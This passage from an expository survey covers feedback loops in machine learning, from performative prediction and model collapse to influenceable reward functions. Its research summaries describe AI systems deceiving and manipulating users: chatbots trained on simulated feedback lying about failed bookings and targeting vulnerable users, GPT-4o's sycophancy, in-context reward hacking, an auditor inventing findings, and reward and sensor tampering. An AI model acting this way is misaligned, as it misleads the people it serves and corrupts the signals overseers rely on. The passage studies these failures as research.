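The guarantee needs all three conditions. If the loss has no curvature, even very weak feedback can make the model jump back and forth forever. A neural network's loss usually isn't bowl-shaped as a function of its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions rather than to its parameters. The loss then only has to curve as a function of the predictions, which the usual squared error does. However, this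 approach requires a stricter limit on how the data can change.

Sudden jumps are a more serious problem because many institutions act on cutoffs. Some American school districts predict each student's risk of dropping out and help those whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

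In an extreme version, help always works and every student who goes without it drops out. The school helps everyone if the predicted risk is above one half, and nobody otherwise. If the forecast is 1, all the students get help and none drops out, so retraining on the latest data gives a forecast of 0. Then nobody gets help, everyone drops out, and retraining returns the forecast to 1. No model is stable under retraining.

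Retraining on all the data so far, instead of just the latest year's, shrinks the swings. The forecasts run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and gradually approach one half. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this. If a learning method does nearly as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data, a random choice among the models it has produced is approximately stable. This holds for any response to the predictions, however strong or abrupt, whereas finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable.

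A stable outcome can still be poor. In the school example, about half of the yearly cohorts end up without help and drop out. A forecast that always put the risk at 1 would get every student through school, but it would be wrong about all of them. The model's proxy for the school's goal of graduation is accuracy, yet the most useful forecast here is the least accurate one possible. This conflict doesn't show up in proofs that retraining settles, because the loss measures only accuracy.

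### Hardt's stable signal

The condition of Perdomo and colleagues covers only weak feedback, but a platform that decides which videos people see may have more influence on what they watch than the videos do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong feedback by splitting each outcome in two. If $s$ is a stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, and $f$ is the deployed prediction, the average outcome is

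$$a\,s + b\,f .$$

For videos, the outcome is watch time, and $s$ might be a video's quality. The platform promotes videos it predicts will have long watch times, so $b$ is positive. For traffic forecasts that drive people away from the recommended road, $b$ is negative.

At each retraining, the platform picks a new prediction for every video. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $d$ times the square of the prediction, which discourages extreme values. If $m$ is the average outcome, the quantity to minimise is $(f-m)^2 + d f^2$ plus a constant. Its slope is zero when $(f - m) + d f = 0$, so the best prediction is $m/(1+d)$. Substituting the average outcome for $m$ gives

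$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{a\,s + b\,f}{1+d}.$$

This is another one-line loop. The resting point is $a s/(1 + d - b)$, and each round multiplies the distance from it by $b/(1+d)$. In the table, $a = 1$.

| Feedback $b$ | Penalty $d$ | Distance multiplied each round by | Prediction settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 times the signal |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | nowhere: it grows without limit |
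| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | nowhere: it grows by a constant amount |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 times the signal |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.4 times the signal |

In the first row, a platform's predictions start at zero, rise to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times the signal, and approach 2 times the signal. At that limit, half of the watch time comes from the platform's own promotion. In the second row, the predictions also start at zero but grow to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 times the signal. Any penalty above 0.5 stops this growth, however small the signal is compared with the feedback.

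This is the strongest support so far for the view that a feedback path through data can be controlled. Whenever retraining settles, the prediction is a fixed multiple of the signal, so the platform ranks videos as it would if its own promotion had no effect. In Hardt's example, a click is 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality. Retraining still converges to quality, but slowly, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. Rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after every round, instead of using the penalty, also recovers the ranking under any positive feedback. Developers can estimate $b$ from the changes between successive models.

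The result concerns only the ranking of predictions. A penalised model settles on predictions that are too low by a factor of $1 + d$. With $b = 1.5$ and $d = 1$, it predicts 2 when the outcome is 4. This error would matter to a lender setting interest rates, but not for ranking a list of videos.

Moving to the stable model of the original, unpenalised loss would make the predictions match the outcomes, but with feedback this strong it would also reverse the ranking of the videos. The same formula gives that model as $s/(1-b)$, which is −2 times the signal for $b = 1.5$. Deploying it produces an outcome of $s - 3s = -2s$, which is the same as its prediction.

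The ranking is also reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. For example, one video might have a signal of 1 and $b = 0.5$, and another a signal of 0.8 and $b = 0.7$, perhaps because its thumbnail attracts more clicks when the platform promotes it. Without a penalty they settle at 2 and 2.67, so the worse video ranks higher. A penalty of 2 brings them to 0.40 and 0.35 and restores the right order. Hardt's equations allow for such differences and show that a larger penalty makes the ranking depend more on the signal and less on the feedback.

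The analysis depends on two further conditions. First, every kind of item must keep appearing in the data. The hiring algorithm that never receives data on how rejected candidates would have performed violates this condition. Second, the signal must be independent of the model. If the signal drifts for outside reasons, retraining lets the model follow it, but if recommendations change what people like, the model is following preferences it helped to create.

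Even when all of this holds, the signal may differ from the goal. Part of a video's watch time doesn't depend on which recommender is used, and that part may reflect quality, a misleading title or a cliffhanger. Retraining removes the distortion caused by the platform's own influence, but it doesn't correct a proxy that was wrong before deployment, so the failures of the models without feedback remain.

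### Training on model-generated text

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where their own output now accumulates. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on the output of earlier ones and observed what researchers call model collapse, in which the models degenerate and lose the rarer kinds of text first.

Hardt treats human text as the stable signal. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of human text, $P_t$ the current model's distribution, and $\lambda$ the share of the next training set that the current model wrote. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model simply reproduces the mixture:

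$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,P^* + \lambda\,P_t .$$

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by $\lambda$, the synthetic share of the data. If 90% of the data is synthetic, the gap falls below half its original size after seven rounds and below 1% after 44. The gap still goes to zero if the human share falls slowly enough, as with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share falls faster, as with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap shrinks only toward half its original size.

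The equation does not show collapse because it assumes unlimited data. If $\lambda$ is 1, so that no human text enters, it leaves the model unchanged. With limited data, a model can lose words through sampling error. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of a model's output. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. A new model that learns only from a sample without the word will never use it, and neither will its successors. Such errors build up when nothing corrects them, but fresh human text can bring the lost word back.

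Developers can also keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding each generation's output to a growing pool, instead of replacing the earlier data, avoids collapse. The original human text stays in the pool, so rare words never vanish from it. But a large pool is slow to correct. If the original pool was unrepresentative and a tenth of each addition is fresh human text, then by Hardt's formula, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. When each training set contains only fresh text and the latest model's output, in the same proportions, halving the gap takes seven more rounds.

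These results make runaway collapse look avoidable, as long as developers can tell which text is human. That is becoming harder because people write with the help of language models and pick up phrases from them. If half of the tenth labeled human actually follows the current model, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the gap takes 14 rounds to halve instead of seven. If all of it does, no stable signal remains. Even text that people write unaided may change because they have read model output, and then $P^*$ moves with the model.

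### Feedback without retraining

The loops described so far pass through new training data, which developers have time to inspect before the next model. An AI agent can close a loop within a single task, because its actions change what it reads next. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) includes one example in which an agent is told to raise engagement on Twitter. The agent checks how its earlier tweets performed and writes more controversial ones, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

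The model's weights don't change, so neither a penalty during training nor fresh human text would affect this loop. Pan and colleagues distinguish it from a second process, in which the agent changes its overall approach after the environment responds, for example by working around an error message. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets miss the most harmful behaviour. A test that asks for one tweet measures how toxic the first tweet is, but the harm appears only after the agent sees how people reacted and tries again.

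## When outputs change what people want or approve

Hardt's results don't cover a recommender that changes people's tastes. Such a recommender also changes the target of any controller meant to satisfy those people. The controller can then close the gap between what people want and what they receive either by giving them more of what they want or by getting them to want what they already receive.

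Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

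### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \rangle .$$

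$S$ and $A$ are still the states of the outside world and the AI's actions. The model adds $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything in the person that affects how they judge a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The rule $T$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the next cognitive state, and both can depend on the AI's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game between a human and a robot also had a $\theta$, but the robot could not change it.

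In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system has two possible actions toward one person, Bob. It can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the actions as follows.

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| natural | 10 | −100 |
| conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

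Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, much as some recommenders maximise clicks. Over three steps, doing nothing gives a total of 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100, 100 and 100, a total of 100. Over $H$ steps the totals are $10H$ and $100H - 200$, so changing Bob gives the higher total whenever there are at least three steps. Bob reports his opinion accurately at every step, so the sensor has no error, but the system still does something he did not want at the start.

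Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that the AI can't undo. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any the system could earn without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough period, because the permanent gain eventually outweighs any temporary loss.

Shortening the period that the system plans for can prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. If the system planned for two steps instead of three, it would leave Bob alone. But clickbait gets a high score immediately and makes users distrust the site later. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore chooses it every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

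### Eight definitions of alignment

If Bob's judgement can change, a designer has to decide which version of it counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. They say an AI influences Bob if his cognitive states evolve differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. The table shows what the AI should do under each answer over three steps when Bob starts in his natural state.

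| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Treatment of Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | changes him | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | changes him | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | leaves him alone | can lock in his first opinions |
| Natural shifts reward | the judgements Bob would have had without the AI | leaves him alone | gives up on helping people improve their judgement |
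| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not change how his judgement evolves | leaves him alone | often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | that of one state the designers pick | depends on their pick | someone must decide which state is right |
| ParetoUD | that of every state Bob could reach | leaves him alone | often allows nothing except inaction |

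Final reward is the most permissive. It favours changing Bob even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives a reward of 100 to the action that converted him. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human ratings resembles this definition, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

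Initial reward seems safer because the system can't raise its score by changing the preferences it is judged by. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Collecting fresh data wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a converted Bob would again say he wants more. This weakens Shah's proposal to keep asking people what they want, at least when the system that asks has also shaped the answers.

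Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. The natural shifts definition has the same problem. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the definition still uses that ambition to evaluate what the assistant does.

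ParetoUD avoids all these results. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one cognitive state without making it worse for another. The rule allows influence that every version of the person welcomes. But people who disagree with their former selves tend to disagree about the very actions being judged. Natural Bob objects to even one conspiracy video, so the only acceptable policy is inaction, and Bob gets no benefit from the system.

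### Why no controller can choose the target

Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want to hear from it. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even on days when she will be too tired to want one. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob: 10 and −100 when tired, −100 and 100 when energised.

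Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the states, actions and scores can give both answers, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Treating them differently requires something more, such as a view about which version of a person has more authority, or about which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate. People may also disagree about Diana, who might rightly resent a machine that overrides her wish for a rest.

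A controller can't determine which of two targets is right. More gain would convert Bob faster, and a better sensor would record his new opinions more accurately. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a definition, an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward can represent it, provided that each state includes the full history. The calculation is then routine, but the mathematics doesn't determine which definition to choose.

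One reply is that Bob acquired false beliefs, not new preferences, so a system could judge its actions by what he would want if he knew the truth. This works for some cases, and Carroll and colleagues agree that treating changes of belief separately from changes of preference often makes more sense. It is less helpful for Diana, who knows the same facts about exercise before and after the change. Someone would also have to separate beliefs from moods, habits and values in real human feedback, and the usual methods of learning a reward mix them together.

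Another reply is that each person has one true reward function behind the shifting ones, so the designers' job is to find it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. Even if it does, finding it would require correcting for every bias in what people say, or putting people in an ideal state of mind before asking them, and nobody knows how to do either.

These examples are small and use invented scores, so they show that all the definitions can fail but not how often they would. The analysis also depends on a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is harder to give for a news feed than for a personal trainer. Still, the problem remains even though the analysis assumes that designers know every reward function and how each one changes. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people manage to help friends with changing wishes without first settling the philosophy. They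 suggest aiming for acceptable trade-offs rather than an optimum.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose to control how much and in what way. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. Their model tracks three things that change together:

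$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's layered preferences and $b$ their beliefs. The AI chooses the action $a$, and $m$ is how the product presents it, such as the order of options on a screen. Separating $a$ from $m$ helps show whether a change in someone's preferences came from the algorithm or from the design around it, which companies and institutions control.

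The system tries to increase its best estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that meet five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the layers, as when someone takes on extra work to support a family and then never sees them. At the end of the period, the person should endorse what happened. The system must keep its influence within limits and must not, on average, add to the factual errors that shape what people want. When it is unsure of someone's preferences, it should keep their options open.

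The limit on influence is the most concrete of the five. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline for comparison, and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The constraint is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Kanwal and Tran intend the last condition to limit how fast preferences change, but it caps how far they are from the baseline. With a cap of 5 on a 100-point scale, a system could move someone 5 points in one week and hold them there until the total budget $B$ ran out. A system that moved them 1 point a week would exceed the cap in the sixth week. The formula also compares averages, so a system with even odds of pushing a person 20 points to the left or 20 to the right would have an average effect of zero.

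Better formulas could fix both faults, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a tutoring program with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works for protecting people from manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone preserves the harm.

Measurement is also difficult because nobody can observe $\theta$ or $b$ directly. The system must infer them from clicks, ratings and conversation, all of which it affects. Even asking a question can alter the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

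The endorsement constraint has the same judge as Carroll and colleagues' final reward, so the endorsement of a person the system has successfully manipulated would satisfy it. The proposal therefore relies on its limits on influence and factual error to catch manipulation. Kanwal and Tran move the value question into the choice of baseline, budgets and distance measure, where people can at least see and debate the choices, and they don't claim to have avoided it. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction so often, and suggest that the demands on a system should grow with its influence.

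### Training on simulated users

Bob shows that a system can gain by changing someone, but not that training would find such a strategy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated answers more likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. The experiment used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

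- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded a chatbot that gave it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, they had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards.
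- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four and then grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, did not mention the dangers of actions they were considering, and agreed with their political views, however extreme. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

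Only some of the four cases involve a target that the chatbot can influence. The therapy and political users already wanted what the chatbot learned to give them, so those results are ordinary proxy failures that a model with fixed preferences could predict. The booking lies changed what users believed about the outcome, which distorted their ratings. Only the advice conversations include the full path, in which the chatbot changes what a person does and then benefits from how they feel about it. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic when it applies to every user.

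They therefore also tested what happens when only a minority of users are vulnerable, by varying the share of users in the therapy conversations who would reward harmful advice. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else sound advice. The result held even when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

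Such a chatbot is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to catch it, as the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking case, however, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had blocked lying, the easiest way to earn a good rating, so training reinforced another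 way that the filter was worse at detecting.

No real people took part in the simulations. Williams and colleagues argue that their results require only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading real raters about factual and coding questions. The simulations are good evidence that training will exploit opportunities to get better feedback by influencing users when they exist. They don't show how easily real people change, because the researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation.

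### The GPT-4o update

A few months later OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found this kind of signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

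OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results over their impressions and released the update.

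The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of sensor as the new reward signal, users' thumbs-up ratings. If those ratings favour flattery, a model trained on them will flatter people and then do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour as well as their own taste, so their doubts were the closest thing to an independent measurement.

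OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation allows for the possibility that the update changed what users wanted, but OpenAI published no evidence that it did. A fixed taste for agreement is enough to explain the episode. The episode also shows a larger feedback loop correcting the model. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and it began to restore the previous version the next day. The correction came quickly because many people could see that the answers were bad. If the update had gradually made users fonder of flattery, they would have complained less as the problem grew.

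### Loops of belief between people and chatbots

A feedback loop of belief requires that the chatbot's answers change what a person believes, and that the person's new belief changes what the chatbot says next. Suppose that each extra point of confidence in the chatbot's answer raises the user's confidence by $u$ points, and each extra point of the user's confidence raises the chatbot's by $v$ points. The loop gain is $uv$. As long as it is below 1, an initial one-point rise in the user's confidence grows to $1/(1-uv)$ points, which is about 1.33 if $u$ and $v$ are both 0.5 and about 5.3 if both are 0.9.

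Several experiments measure the first link. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model shifted belief substantially in whichever direction it argued. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

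Participants also rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy theory, and they trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would favour the model that misled people, even though the participants had no initial preference for being misled.

People may resist persuasion by a chatbot less than persuasion by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with something whose opinion they considered fixed.

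Other evidence counts against the simplest kind of echo chamber, in which a chatbot entrenches people's political opinions by agreeing with everything they say. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their views, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but did not strengthen views on average. If the same holds elsewhere, agreeable chatbots may entrench political opinions less than critics fear.

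None of these experiments closes the loop. The researchers told the chatbot which side to take, so the user's new belief couldn't change its position, and $v$ was in effect zero. In Williams and colleagues' political conversations, the chatbot learned to infer a user's opinion and agree with it, which is a version of the second link. But the simulated users' opinions never changed, so $u$ was zero. Multiplying an estimate of $u$ from one study by an estimate of $v$ from another would be a guess, particularly because the people, topics and chatbots all differ.

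### How strong is the path?

In direct conversation, current models are very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Much of the advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

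Everyday use is different, because people rarely ask a chatbot to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants that covered both situations. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

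| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| one open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to have such conversations outside the experiment. Tadepalli reached a similar view a week earlier in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He argues that AI systems that outperform the best human persuaders in studies should have visibly affected politics by now, and that there is no evidence they have.

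Leaving out the path from outputs to opinions would cause an error of about one point in a model of how an ordinary chatbot affects its users' political opinions over two months. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Similarly, in the toy loop, a target that moves slowly compared with the correction barely worsens the controller's performance.

But the result doesn't transfer to every system. An average shift of one point is compatible with no effect on 98% of people and a 50-point shift in the other 2%, the share of vulnerable users that was enough for Williams and colleagues' chatbot to learn to target them. The published averages neither show nor rule out such a split. The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction and wasn't trained on which arguments worked, so the experiment didn't measure the influence of a system optimised to find where people are most easily swayed.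 And political opinion is only one part of what people want. They may hold firmer views on economic policy than on whether an answer was helpful, which is the kind of judgement raters supply. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

How far ahead a system plans also matters. Suppose that Bob became a conspiracy theorist only after $n$ exposures, each of which he rated at −100. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout would then earn $100H - 200n$, against $10H$ for doing nothing, so influencing him gives a higher total once $H$ exceeds about $2.2n$. Weaker influence delays the reward, but a system that plans far enough ahead still has an incentive to change him. If it takes 50 exposures, a system that plans for a single conversation has no reason to try, but one that maximises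 his ratings over a year of daily use does.

When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, they found no worse behavior, but they attributed this to unstable training rather than to a lack of incentive. A developer who trains on single answers can more safely assume that preferences stay fixed than one who trains a companion chatbot to keep its users for years. Where that assumption isn't safe, the developer needs methods that remove the incentive to influence people, or at least detect the resulting influence.

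### When institutions stop depending on people

AI could also weaken people's influence over institutions without changing anyone's preferences. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two mechanisms that keep economies, cultures and states serving people fairly well, as they do now. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second mechanism is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

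In the economy, the loop runs from work to wages to spending and back to work. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, a share that has changed little in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and firms would produce for whoever or whatever held the money instead.

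The political loop has a similar weak point. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and listen to them, but it would have less reason if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits. In culture, AI systems could replace people as artists, advisers and companions, and so influence which ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because people and firms invest less in skills that AI may soon replace.

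A simple model leaves out a path in Bob's case, but a model may also include a corrective path that is disappearing in the world. The cruise-control formula shows what happens when that path weakens, though Kulveit and colleagues don't use equations. With a loop gain of 9, feedback cuts the effect of a disturbance to a tenth. If the gain falls to 1, half of the effect remains. People could want the same things, and vote and shop as before, but each vote and purchase would move the system less.

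Ordinary economic statistics might not show the change. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, growth looks excellent and people stay rich in absolute terms, while AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or other basics because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use. Both could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its designers, so aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent them.

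Kulveit and colleagues answer two common objections. The first is that past technologies made most people better off. They reply that those technologies automated narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly every task. The second is that people might notice and organise. They reply that people would have to do so through states, media and markets that were coming to depend on them less.

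*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises how this account and a related one by Kasirzadeh treat mechanisms. It says such gradual scenarios assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. But the loss of power could itself interrupt that progress. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote for some time, and a government that restricts automation in response would close a corrective loop. A gradual process also gives people longer to react than a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues have reasons to expect the reaction to fail, but the outcome depends on how fast and how strong it is compared with the pressure to automate, and they don't estimate either.

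The persuasion experiments bear on the cultural part of the argument. If eight weeks of covert persuasion barely move opinion, companies and governments may find it harder to talk people out of resisting than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. The economic part depends instead on whether firms keep needing human work, and a sustained fall in labour's 60% share of income would be an early sign that they don't. Even that wouldn't show how much influence people could keep by owning shares, receiving public payments or passing laws.

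## When outputs reach the reward channel

Feedback through people and data changes something that a sensor then measures. An AI system with enough access can get a high score more directly by changing the sensor itself, or the program that turns readings into a score. The worker at the nitroglycerin factory did this by using a cold tap to lower a thermometer's reading. This method works without any retraining or change in what people want.

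### Gaming a score and changing it

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the program still outscored human players on average. The game counted every point correctly, so this was an ordinary proxy failure, like the over-optimisation of a fixed reward model.

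Developers still make this kind of mistake. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation by itself, and the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to fool. The auditor did not alter the scoring program in either case.

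Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with agents that interfere with the scoring. Their distinctions are easiest to see if we write the reward at time $t$ as

$$R_t = F_t\big(O_t(S_t)\big).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world, $O_t$ is how the sensors turn that state into readings, and $F_t$ is the reward function, the program that turns readings into a score. The boat reached a state that scored too high under $F_t$. An agent that tampers with the reward function changes $F_t$, either by editing the program or by corrupting the feedback that trains it. An agent that tampers with the inputs changes $O_t$. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

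The boundary depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head also changes how the world maps onto its camera image, but in a way its designers expected. The distinction matters because a better reward function would have kept the boat on the course, but it wouldn't help against an agent that can replace the function.

### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a map of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so feedback appears as a chain through time, in which each action affects the next state, which then affects the next action.

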